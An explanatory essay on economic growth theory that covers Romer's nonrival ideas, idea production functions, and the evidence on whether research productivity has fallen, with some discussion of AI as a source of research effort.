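These figures are evidence against the expectation that growth must slow as countries get richer. They are weaker evidence that the marginal product of knowledge increases, because the number of people looking for new ideas also rose over these centuries.

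After the regressions on investment described in the previous section, Romer withdrew the claim that capital accumulation by itself could drive long-run growth. Romer concluded that growth must depend mainly on something that does not rise one for one with investment in physical capital. Romer also criticized the 1986 model for a "sleight of hand" in treating the results of a firm's research as an ordinary input, which the firm would have to duplicate for every new factory.

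*Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) provided the replacement and won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics. It starts from a distinction between rival and nonrival goods. Only one person at a time can use a rival good, such as a tractor or an hour of a surgeon's work. A nonrival good, such as a design or a formula, can serve any number of people at once. Jones gives the example of oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, salts and sugar that saves children with diarrhoea. Each child needs a separate dose, but the recipe does not become scarcer as more parents use it.

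### The replication argument

Romer illustrated the consequence with a company that makes computer disk drives. In his example, engineers spend 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte drive, and one factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 of them a year. To double output, the company builds an identical second factory and hires another 100 workers, but it does not have to design the drive again. With 20,000 hours of design work, the engineers could instead have produced a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make.

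| Design hours | Factories | Workers | Storage made per year (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 2 | 200 | 4 million |
| 20,000 | 2 | 200 | 6 million |

(Romer's text has trillions of megabytes, but 100,000 drives of 20 megabytes hold 2 million.)

Doubling the rival inputs doubles output, and doubling the design work as well can triple it. If output is F(A, X), where A stands for ideas and X for all the rival inputs, then F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). As long as better ideas are useful, F(2A, 2X) > 2F(A, X). Production therefore has increasing returns to ideas and rival inputs taken together.

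The argument holds even if returns to research are low. In the example, twice the design work improves the drive by only 50%, so design work has diminishing returns. Had it improved the drive by just 1%, doubling every input would still have slightly more than doubled output.

The argument is about what would happen if all rival inputs doubled, so a country's inability to double its land does not refute it. But the country does need new ideas to make up for its fixed land.

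Jones argues that income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per person, because ideas are nonrival. A growing population has to share out its machines, but everyone can use the same idea. One more computer makes one worker more productive, whereas the first spreadsheet program could make any number of workers more productive. An idea that raises everyone's output by 1% adds as much output as 10,000 workers in an economy of one million workers, and as much as a million workers in an economy of 100 million.

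Skills are different too. Romer classed a person's ability to add as rival, because the person can be in only one place at a time and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. AI weakens this contrast, since a developer who has trained a model once can run many copies of it. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns*, from a research group that studies trends in AI, derives a similar replication argument from this. If T is the computing power spent on training a model and I the computing power spent on running it, then

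output is proportional to I × T^c

Running twice as many copies doubles output. Training with twice the computing power also makes each copy more efficient, by a factor of 2^c. Epoch AI puts c at around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling the computing power for both training and running copies would quadruple output. Even if c were 0.5, output would rise 2.8-fold.

The calculation leaves out any fall in prices as output grows. It also holds only up to a point, because more training eventually stops improving performance on a given task. And although the trained model is nonrival, every running copy occupies chips that could be used for something else.

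### Who pays for ideas

Increasing returns create a problem for competitive markets, as the farm from the first section illustrates. With 100 acres and 25 workers, it produced 500 bushels, and paying each acre and each worker its marginal product used up the whole harvest. Suppose a plant breeder develops a seed that raises the harvest by 20%, to 600 bushels. The marginal products of land and labour also rise by 20%, so paying them in full takes all 600 bushels and leaves nothing for the breeder.

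Competition among seed sellers leads to the same result. Once a new variety exists, anyone can multiply the seed, and competition pushes its price down to the cost of multiplying it. A breeder who foresees this will not start the research, because seed sales would not recover its cost.

A patent solves the problem by letting the breeder charge more than the cost of copying. If the farm pays 60 bushels for the right to use the seed, it still has 540 to share between land and labour, 40 more than before. Land and labour get less than their marginal products, and the difference funds the research. In Romer's model, inventors hold patents and compete to enter the market, so on average their profits just cover the cost of their designs.

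A patent gives its owner only partial control. In Romer's example, nobody may make widgets without the inventor's permission, but another inventor may read the patent and use the knowledge in it to design a "wodget". The first inventor earns nothing from this use. In the model, private firms therefore do less research than would be best for society.

Firms need market power to pay for research out of their sales, but there are other ways to fund it. In the 1960s the economist Karl Shell proposed a model in which the government funds research from taxes. In Arrow's theory of learning by doing, knowledge needs no separate funding because it is a by-product of investment.

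### Using ideas and finding them

Nonrivalry removes one obstacle to lasting growth, because an idea is not used up when more people use it. This result requires only the assumption that copying an idea costs far less than discovering it.

The nonrivalry of ideas does not determine how hard the next idea is to find. Imagine two economies where everyone can use every idea immediately and free of charge, and the same number of researchers work every year. In one, their discoveries raise output by 1% each year, and growth never ends. In the other, the first year's discoveries raise output by 1%, the second year's by 0.5%, the third year's by 0.25%, and so on, so output never rises by much more than 2% in total.

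Romer's 1990 model belongs to the first kind because of a separate assumption about research:

growth rate of A = δ × R

Here A is the stock of knowledge, R is research effort and δ is a constant. A fixed number of researchers then raises knowledge by the same percentage every year, however much people already know. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", and chose the equation partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were diminishing.

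Jones kept this equation but treated knowledge as rival, like a machine, and found that output per person still grows forever. The permanent growth in Romer's model therefore comes from the assumption about research and does not depend on nonrivalry. Jones had already objected in 1995 that this assumption fits the data badly, because research effort had risen greatly while growth had not.

The equation resembles the AK model, with knowledge in place of capital, and is just as fragile, as Romer acknowledged in 1994. With a constant research effort, growth keeps slowing if existing knowledge helps research slightly less than in proportion, and knowledge becomes infinite in finite time if it helps slightly more. Romer had written in 1990 that whether opportunities for research are running out is an empirical question that this kind of theory cannot resolve.

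## How growth models describe the production of ideas

Romer's equation is one case of a more general rule, the idea production function, which links research effort and existing knowledge to new knowledge:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the new knowledge that researchers add per year. As before, R is research effort and A is the stock of knowledge. Anything that makes research more productive at every level of knowledge raises the constant δ.

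The exponent λ describes duplication. If λ is one, twice as many researchers discover twice as much in a year. If it is 0.75, they discover only 1.68 times as much, because some of them unknowingly do the same work, which economists call "stepping on toes". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) cites an argument by Ekerdt and Wu that about half of the apparent effect comes instead from a decline in researchers' average ability as their number grows, since the most able people go into research first. This is Marshall's problem of unequal doses, and it would not arise with identical copies of an AI system.

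The last term describes how existing knowledge affects research. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Suppose that a fixed number of researchers start with a stock of knowledge of 100 and add 2 in the first year. The value of β determines what the same people achieve once the stock has reached 200:

| β | New knowledge per year | Growth rate |
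|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.7 | 2.8% |
| 0 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 2 | 1% |
| 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Romer's model sets β to zero and λ to one, so constant effort produces a constant growth rate. When β is below zero, discoveries speed up later research enough that growth accelerates. With β at −0.5, the researchers in the example would reach infinite knowledge after 100 years, so the equation can't hold indefinitely. When β is above zero, each advance makes the next proportional gain harder and growth slows, although knowledge still increases without limit.

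The row for 0.5 shows why people can disagree about whether ideas are getting harder to find. The researchers add more knowledge each year than they used to, but less as a percentage of what they already know. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) gives the semiconductor industry as a real case where ideas have become easier to find in absolute terms but harder in percentage terms. The same effort adds less new knowledge in absolute terms only when β is above one.

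### More researchers, similar growth

If β is zero, growth should rise with the number of researchers. Charles Jones disputed this prediction in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). Kortum (1997) reports in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* that American research employment rose sixfold over four decades, while productivity growth stayed roughly constant. If productivity had been growing at 1.4% a year at the start, then under Romer's equation it would have been growing at 8.4% a year by the end.

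Duplication alone can't explain the discrepancy. With λ at 0.75, six times as many researchers should still have raised growth 3.8-fold. To keep the increase below 10%, λ would have to be about 0.05, so doubling the number of researchers would raise the pace of discovery by less than 4%.

A fall in δ, perhaps because research became more bureaucratic, is another possible explanation, but a positive β is a simpler one, though its size has to be measured. The fall in δ would have had to cancel the growth in research effort almost exactly for decades, and in several countries, since Jones found similar trends in France, Germany and Japan.

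Older history doesn't settle the question. Population and technology accelerated together over most of the last million years, as Romer's equation implies, but Jones (1998) points out in *Growth* that a model with a positive β fits that record too.

### The long-run growth rate

With a positive β, knowledge can keep growing at a constant rate only if research effort also grows. The growth rate is δ × R^λ / A^β, and this fraction stays constant when its top and bottom grow equally fast. If R grows at rate g_R, the top grows at λ × g_R. If A grows at rate g_A, the bottom grows at β × g_A. Setting the two equal gives

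g_A = λ × g_R / β

The economy moves towards this rate from either side. If knowledge grows faster than this, A^β grows faster than R^λ and growth slows. If knowledge grows more slowly, growth speeds up.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues for 1930 to 2015. In these estimates, research effort grew by 4.3% a year, and β is 3.1 when λ is set to one. The formula then gives growth in total factor productivity of about 1.4% a year. Total factor productivity is the part of output not explained by measured capital and labour. If research effort grew by 1% a year, productivity would grow by about 0.3% a year in the long run.

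The slowdown would take decades, as the equation shows when growth in research effort drops from 4.3% to a lower rate:

| Growth of effort | Growth of A after 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | A after 100 years (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% (no change) | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 4.0 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.45% | 2.0 |
| 0% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.7 |

Even in the last row, where the number of researchers never rises again, they improve technology by about 70% in a century.

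The share of people who do research works like the saving rate in Solow's model. Doubling it doubles the growth rate at first, but A^β then catches up and growth returns to its old rate. Technology ends up 2^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been, or about 25% higher with these numbers. The share can't exceed 100%, so in the long run the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. World population is growing by about 1% a year, and that rate is falling. Continued growth at the pace of the last century would therefore need another source of research effort, such as AI.

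Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. Research within the economy produces the growth, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which most of these models take as given.

Long-run growth depends on λ and β only through their ratio. MacAskill and Moorhouse prefer to set λ at 0.75, which lowers the estimate of β to 2.4 and leaves predicted growth almost unchanged at 1.3%. But the value of λ matters much more when effort rises suddenly. Raising the pace of progress tenfold at once takes ten times as much effort if λ is one, and 21.5 times as much if it is 0.75. To keep up that pace, effort would then have to grow by about 40% a year, ten times the 4% that they assume for human research. With λ at 0.75, effort would be about 620 times its level before the jump by the end of a decade.

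### Spreading research over more products

Some economists accepted Jones's evidence but rejected the conclusion that lasting growth needs a growing population. Alwyn Young's *Growth Without Scale Effects* proposed one alternative, which is unrelated to Allyn Young's 1928 argument. In models of this type, a larger economy makes more kinds of product, and research on one product does little for the others.

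Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten on each, and every product improves by 2% a year. If the numbers later grow to 6,000 researchers and 600 products, each product still has ten researchers and still improves by 2% a year. Total research effort has risen sixfold without any change in growth, even though β is zero for every product.

This has very different consequences for policy. If a permanent subsidy increases the number of researchers per product to twelve, growth is permanently higher, and it continues even if the population stops rising.

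Jones objected that these results depend on the number of products growing exactly in proportion to population. If it instead grows in proportion to population^0.9, each product has 26% more researchers once the population has risen tenfold, and growth keeps rising. With an exponent of 1.1, each product has 21% fewer researchers after the same tenfold rise. Improvement in each product eventually fades, and the remaining growth comes from the increasing variety of products, which again depends on population growth.

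Even if this objection is right, the theory could still be a good approximation for a century, as with Solow's objection to the AK model, because a change of 26% during a tenfold rise in population would be hard to detect. Economists can't distinguish the theory from semi-endogenous growth using total numbers of researchers. A better test is whether a constant number of researchers can keep improving a single product at a constant rate.

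### Why better ideas might be harder to find

The idea production function assumes a value of β without explaining it. Kortum derived a value from a model of search in which each researcher draws possible production techniques at random from a fixed distribution, and a new technique is useful only if it is better than the best one so far.

Under these assumptions, the chance that the next draw beats the best of K earlier draws is about 1/K, whatever the distribution looks like, so improvements become rarer. For example, after a thousand days of weather records in a stable climate, the chance that the next day will be the hottest yet is about one in a thousand. Each doubling of the total number of draws therefore produces roughly the same number of improvements, and a constant flow of patents requires more and more research.

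How large the improvements are depends on the distribution. Kortum used a Pareto distribution, in which the share of techniques better than x is x^(−k) for some number k. The best of K draws is then roughly K^(1/k). Writing A for the best technique so far, K is roughly A^k. If researchers make R new draws a year, K rises by R a year, and by the chain rule

dA/dt = (1/k) × R × A^(1−k)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = k. If k is 3.1, doubling the total number of draws improves the best technique by 25%, however good it already is.

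If the quality of techniques instead follows an exponential distribution, which has far fewer outstanding techniques, each doubling of the draws improves the best technique found by a fixed amount rather than a fixed percentage. The growth rate then falls towards zero even if research grows exponentially. If quality has a maximum, the best technique approaches it and progress stops.

In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), an earlier version of the work, Kortum showed that the Pareto form follows from the requirement that patents be, on average, constant percentage improvements. Kortum chose the distribution to produce steady growth, so steady growth is not independent evidence for it. For simplicity, the 1994 model also leaves out any help that one discovery gives to the search for others, though Kortum suggested that later models could let research successes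 improve the distribution.

The model explains why firms keep paying for research as improvements become rarer. In a larger economy, a better technique is used to make more goods, so the value of a patent rises as fast as the cost of finding a patentable technique. In the model, research eventually stops if the population stops growing.

### Combining old ideas

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) instead treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Edison, for instance, combined the light bulb with the idea of a gas distribution network to arrive at domestic electric lighting. If each of N ideas can be in or out of a combination, there are 2^N combinations. Twenty ideas give about a million and forty give about a trillion, and each successful combination adds another idea to combine.

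On this view, people will not run out of possible ideas. Most combinations are worthless, though. When Romer presented such calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Researchers have to find out which ones are good, and Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than by their supply.

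Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, combined this picture with Kortum's. Each combination is a recipe whose quality is a random draw, and researchers have evaluated all the recipes that they can make from N ingredients. With an exponential distribution, the best of K recipes is proportional to the logarithm of K. Since K is 2^N, that makes it proportional to N:

| Ingredients (N) | Recipes (K) | Quality of the best recipe (log K) |
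|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 13.9 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 27.7 |

Doubling the number of ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe, so if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, that quality does too. This result holds without the unusually large share of outstanding techniques that Kortum had to assume.

Growth in this model still depends on population, despite recombination. Jones assumes that researchers add ingredients according to a rule of the same form as the idea production function, with existing ingredients helping less than proportionately. The number of ingredients, N, therefore keeps growing exponentially only if the number of researchers does. Under this rule, going from 40 to 41 ingredients also means learning the quality of another trillion recipes, and the model does not explain how anyone could do that. Weitzman's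 limit thus remains part of the assumption about how fast N grows.

The result also depends on exactly how the quality of techniques is distributed. If the logarithm of quality follows a bell curve, growth accelerates without limit. With a Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, quality rises only by a constant amount each year. Nobody can observe how good the undiscovered techniques are, so these models can show which assumptions would produce steady growth but not that it will continue.

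Kortum's model and Jones's recombination model make different testable predictions about the flow of valuable new ideas. The flow stays constant in Kortum's model, because each idea is a sizeable percentage improvement, but has to rise in Jones's, where each improvement is smaller. Kortum had found little trend in the number of patents that Americans took out at home. Jones points to large increases in annual patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications. This later evidence favours Jones's model only modestly, because patent and paper counts also depend on what inventors choose to patent and how scientists divide their results into articles.

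### The burden of learning

Research may also become harder because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones) developed this explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). As knowledge accumulates, people can study for longer, which leaves less time for research, or specialise more narrowly. Someone who starts at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses an eighth of a research career. Specialists can start research earlier but need colleagues to cover what they have not learned, so teams become larger.

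Jones tested the theory on records of individual inventors. Over time, they made their first inventions at a later age, specialised more and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn, which the theory explains. Any one of the trends over time could have another cause. Cheap communication, for example, makes teamwork easier, but it does not explain the differences between fields.

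This mechanism makes β positive even if good ideas remain plentiful, because the difficulty lies in training each new generation of researchers. Better teaching or better summaries of the literature would ease the burden of learning but would not improve the odds in Kortum's search.

### AI as an aid to search

If the obstacle is the number of combinations to test, a tool that picks out promising ones could speed up research considerably. Agrawal and colleagues model a scientific team that has to find a question, an idea, a design and a test result. In their model, new knowledge per scientist equals the existing stock of knowledge multiplied by the team's productivity at each of the four stages.

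In their example, a team wants a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. If only one of a million candidates works, a random test has a one-in-a-million chance of success. If an AI model raises the chance to one in a thousand, the team needs about a thousand tests on average, and raising it to one in a hundred cuts this to about a hundred. However, AI can't raise the chance of success above one, nor the chances of finding a question and an idea. Once these chances are high, the number of tests a scientist can run determines how fast research proceeds.

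Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain indispensable at some of the stages over perhaps the next ten years. Their own chapter gives a reason for caution about this assumption. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning from few examples, AI systems' scores rose from low single digits in 2025 to 54% by January 2026, compared with 60% for an individual human.

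Their conclusions about growth depend even more on the choice of β. They use Romer's equation, with β equal to zero, so an AI tool that doubles the productivity of research permanently doubles the growth rate. If β is 3.1 and λ is one, the same tool doubles the growth rate only at first and eventually leaves the level of technology 25% higher than it would otherwise have been. To raise growth permanently, the tools would have to keep improving. Improvements that raised δ by 10% every year would add about 3.2 percentage points to annual growth.

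The model offers only limited support for setting β to zero. Agrawal and colleagues assume that teams can examine a number of combinations proportional to existing knowledge, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially. The chance of finding a usable idea is then roughly proportional to knowledge, but only while that chance is small. If it starts at 10% and knowledge grows tenfold, it rises to about 65%, which leaves little room for further increases. Growth would then slow unless something else changed.

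Better search may also change which ideas people look for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine are. Distant combinations fail more often but add more knowledge when they succeed. In one successful example, doctors doing early screening adopted software that scientists had used to sharpen blurred images from the Hubble telescope. In the model, AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, so one might expect firms to attempt more distant combinations.

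But rival firms have AI too, so the next innovation comes sooner and ends a successful firm's monopoly by replacing its product. Distant combinations also open up more opportunities for rivals, which shortens the monopoly further. In the baseline simulation, firms choose increasingly distant combinations until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then shift back towards safer ones. Knowledge growth keeps rising throughout, because more frequent discoveries make up for the smaller steps. In another simulation, where distant discoveries create more openings for rivals and extra firms interfere with each other less, firms shift back when AI performs about 25% of tasks, and knowledge growth starts to fall at about 70%.

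These percentages come from illustrative parameter values rather than estimates, so they are not forecasts. The turn also disappears if distant discoveries open up no more opportunities than nearby ones. In this model, a discovery of a given distance raises knowledge by the same percentage however much people already know. Any slowdown at high levels of automation therefore comes from competition between firms, not from ideas becoming harder to find.

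## Whether research productivity has fallen

Growth models don't determine the size of β, so it has to be measured. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) published the best-known measurements in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. Their critics mostly accept that research effort has risen enormously and growth has not, but they disagree about the cause. It may lie in the ideas themselves, in the researchers, or in the markets that put the ideas to use.

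### From spending to researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a ratio:

research productivity = growth rate of technology / effective number of researchers

The ratio is the constant δ if Romer's equation is right, but if β is above zero, the ratio equals δ × A^(−β) and falls as technology advances.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by scientists' wages, as the OECD explains. Suppose a country spent $100 million on research when a graduate earned $10,000 a year, and now spends $1.2 billion when a graduate earns $60,000. Its spending has risen twelvefold, but its effective number of researchers has only doubled, from 10,000 to 20,000. The measure differs from a headcount because a scientist paid twice the standard wage counts as two.

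In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided U.S. national spending on "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Most of that spending is research and development, but it also includes software, books, music and films. They measured technological growth by the growth of total factor productivity (TFP).

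### The economy, chips, crops, medicine and firms

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of American researchers rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by a factor of less than two. Research productivity, which is TFP growth divided by the effective number of researchers, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. Most of that decline came from the increase in researchers.

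These rates also give an estimate of β. Since research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), it falls by about β% for every 1% that technology advances, so β is the rate of decline divided by the growth rate of technology. The summary table in the 2017 paper has a slightly faster decline for the whole economy, 5.3% a year, and a β of 3.4. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of 3.1 comes from the later data. The same method gives very different values for single products:

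| Case | Period | Annual change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% or −9.9% | 4.5 or 7.2 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −4.4% or −7.3% | 3.8 or 6.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% or −6.1% | 3.7 or 6.8 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | +1.3% or −3.4% | −0.9 or 2.5 |
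| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

(Each crop has two figures because the result depends on how broadly one counts research on it.)

Chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a pattern known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity has fallen faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, but β is far lower for chips because their density grew by about 35% a year, much faster than TFP. Each doubling of chip density makes the same research effort about 13% less productive, compared with about 90% for each doubling of the economy's TFP.

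Medicine gives less consistent results. Research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell. Each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Over the whole period, productivity fell by a factor of 4.8 if one counts clinical trials, but only 1.2 if one counts all publications on cancer. Publications are a poor measure of research effort, so the size of the decline in medicine is very uncertain.

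Bloom and colleagues compared each company's sales growth with its own research. Among 469 listed companies that they could follow over three decades, research productivity fell by an average factor of 9.2. They left out decades in which a company shrank. When they put such companies back and treated any growth below 1% a year as 1%, productivity still fell 7.9-fold. This is the weakest part of their evidence. Companies tend to grow fastest when young, so sales growth per researcher would probably fall as they aged even if inventing had not become harder.

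### Research spread over more products

Research productivity has fallen even within individual products, which counters the theory, developed by Alwyn Young and others, that rising research effort is merely spread over more products. The chip industry came to need 18 times as many researchers to keep improving a single product at the same pace. Keeping crop yields growing at about 1.5% a year took between six and 24 times as many, according to an essay in Asterisk, a magazine.

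New kinds of product, such as steam engines, semiconductors and gene editing, could keep growth going even if every existing product gets harder to improve. Bloom and colleagues considered the extreme case, in which no existing product ever improves and all growth comes from new ones. A constant number of researchers would then have to find new products fast enough to keep the whole economy growing at a constant rate. The economy-wide figures, which count both kinds of growth, rule this out unless something other than research was holding growth back.

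The individual cases are still a small and unusual sample. Chips may have attracted so many researchers because better chips were so valuable. Bloom and colleagues suggest that this growth in the number of researchers may explain why research productivity fell so quickly. An industry that hires fewer researchers should use up its easy improvements more slowly.

### Constant percentage growth as the standard

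The definition of research productivity uses constant percentage growth as its benchmark. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a commentary on the working paper, asked why that should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues conceded in 2017 that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper.

Whether research output is measured by percentage growth or absolute gains matters a great deal for chips. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher added more than 100,000 times as much density in 2014 as in 1971. The choice of measure makes little difference for the economy as a whole. Total factor productivity roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 41-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher is still a more than tenfold fall in absolute terms.

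### Patents per dollar of research

A larger objection is that TFP growth depends both on how much research adds to ideas and on how much ideas add to output, so a fall in growth per researcher could come from either step. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, April 2025, revised May 2026) tries to measure the two steps separately. It matches patents to Census records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021, and counts the patents that these firms had applied for by 2016.

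Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly listed companies, the ratio ended lower than it began, so a study limited to them would have found a decline. Firms also got more patents from extra spending. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its research spending by 10% typically got about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s about 4.6% more. Returns to research still diminished at any given time, since even at the later rate, a firm that doubled its spending got only about 39% more patents.

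In a third test, Fort and colleagues checked whether all firms were getting fewer patents for reasons unrelated to their own research. They ran 18 versions of the test and found a clear long-term decline in only two, though one of those was the most direct version, which compares patents granted with research spending.

Unlike Bloom and colleagues, they adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than graduates' wages, but this doesn't explain the disagreement. Skilled wages have risen faster than consumer prices, so an inflation-adjusted dollar hires less of a researcher's time than it used to. Patents per effective researcher must therefore have risen even more than patents per dollar.

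The link from patents to growth did not weaken either. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster from 1977 to 1982 and 3.7 points faster from 2012 to 2017. But the growth that patents and the firm's size and age could not account for rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily to about its initial level. Over the four decades, patent growth accounted for about 27% of patenting firms' sales growth. These are correlations, and a popular product may lead a firm both to grow and to patent more.

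### Whether patents measure ideas

Companies keep many inventions secret instead of patenting them. Patents also vary in importance, and the standards for granting them change. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with citations from other firms' patents and with "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Citations per research dollar rose. Breakthroughs per dollar rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom and then dropped, but ended above where they started. These results are good evidence against the suspicion that firms have merely been patenting more trivial inventions.

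Even if every patent is a real idea of constant quality, patents per researcher can rise while β is positive. Suppose 10 researchers who start with 100 ideas find 10 new ones a year. Later, 30 researchers who start with 1,000 ideas find 45 a year.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New ideas per researcher | 1 | 1.5 |
| Growth rate of the stock of ideas | 10% | 4.5% |
| Growth rate per researcher | 1% | 0.15% |

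Each researcher finds 50% more ideas than before, yet research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it has fallen by 85%. These numbers correspond to a β of about 0.8 in the idea production function, and new ideas per researcher fall only when β is above one.

Fort and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates measure the flow of patents, not its growth rate. They add that the growth rate of the total US patent stock has also risen since the 1970s, though it has swung widely over the past century. This is evidence against a steady decline. But research spending in their data rose 2.9-fold, so under Romer's equation the growth rate of ideas should have nearly tripled, and a smaller rise would still mean that β is positive. A rising flow of ideas also fits Charles Jones's recombination model, where β is positive. The patent data are strong evidence against a β well above one, if patents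 are the right unit for ideas, but much weaker evidence that β is zero.

A firm's gain from its patents may also come at the expense of other firms. Ando, Bessen and Wang, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018. They found that the returns to research had risen sharply and that new products and methods became obsolete faster as technological rivalry increased. If a company's new drill adds $10 million to its own sales and takes $8 million from a rival's, the economy gains only $2 million. Growing rivalry would explain how firms could earn rising returns from research without speeding up aggregate growth. However, the study covers only manufacturers, whose share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, according to Fort and colleagues.

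### Less able researchers

Another explanation is that the average researcher does achieve less, because researchers have become less able on average. The share of the American workforce that does research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated how much this expansion had lowered researchers' average ability by drawing in less able people.

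They inferred research ability from earnings because nobody can observe it directly. In their model, people differ in how much they gain from college and in how good they are at research and at other graduate jobs, and each person chooses the path with the best reward. In survey data that follow the same people over time, researchers who later left for other work had earned less than those who stayed. This suggests that people on the border between research and other work are less able researchers than average. Expanding the research workforce brings in more people close to that border.

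Ekerdt and Wu concluded that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. The main cause was the growth of college education, which brought less able people into the pool of potential researchers. The share of graduates who went into research shrank, which slightly offset the decline.

Counting effective researchers by dividing spending by graduates' wages does not correct for this. When the average graduate becomes less able, the average wage is what a weaker graduate earns, so dividing by it overstates how much ability the money buys. With a 49% fall in average ability, two researchers in 2017 did about as much as one in 1960. By Bloom and colleagues' measure, research productivity in the whole economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. Halved ability explains part of this but still leaves a fall of about fourfold.

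The distinction matters for forecasts because the decline in researchers' ability stops when the share of people in research stops rising, but the effect of a positive β continues. Earlier estimates attributed the entire decline in research productivity to β. After separating the two effects, Ekerdt and Wu predict long-run growth 1.85 times as high as those estimates imply. In a simple semi-endogenous model, this adds half a percentage point a year, which implies a rise from about 0.6% to 1.1%. Since long-run growth is inversely proportional to β, the same correction would lower a β estimate of 3.1 to about 1.7.

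In an appendix to a later version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) report two checks that do not depend on earnings. Scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on an aptitude test than those in a survey that began in 1979, while the scores of other workers did not shift. After adjusting for the year of each patent, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 43% fewer citations early in their careers than those who started in the 1980s. Ekerdt and Wu note that the second result has other possible explanations. The later inventors may have had less useful experience, for example because of Benjamin Jones's burden of knowledge.

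The direction of the effect is credible, because a threefold expansion would probably not have left average ability unchanged. The figure of 49% is less secure, since it depends on the assumptions that pay tracks the ability to discover things and that abilities follow a particular statistical distribution. The figure can be reconciled with the rise in patents per dollar, because if less able researchers also earn less, a dollar buys as much ability as before.

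### Markets that put ideas to use

TFP depends on both how much knowledge an economy has and how well it uses that knowledge. *Asterisk*'s essay gives the example of plant breeders who keep developing better seeds, but farmers do not buy them because they have not heard of the seeds or think they are risky. Yields would stagnate, and Bloom and colleagues would record falling research productivity even though the breeders were as successful as ever.

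The most efficient firms must also be able to expand. Suppose each worker makes 2 units per hour at one firm and 1 at another, and the better firm employs 60% of the workers. Average output is 1.6 units per hour. If both firms become 10% more productive and their shares of workers stay the same, the average rises by 10%. But if the better firm's share falls to 50%, the average rises to only 1.65, a gain of about 3%.

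According to *Asterisk*, the economist Ryan Decker and colleagues found in US Census records that the typical firm's productivity kept growing as fast as before, but less productive firms gained market share. Another study, by Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates, traced almost all of the loss of dynamism in American business to lagging firms catching up with leaders more slowly. *Asterisk* also reports that stock market investors now value the average patent less, even though firms produce more breakthroughs per research dollar. The lower value could mean either that markets reward inventions less or that the inventions themselves are smaller improvements.

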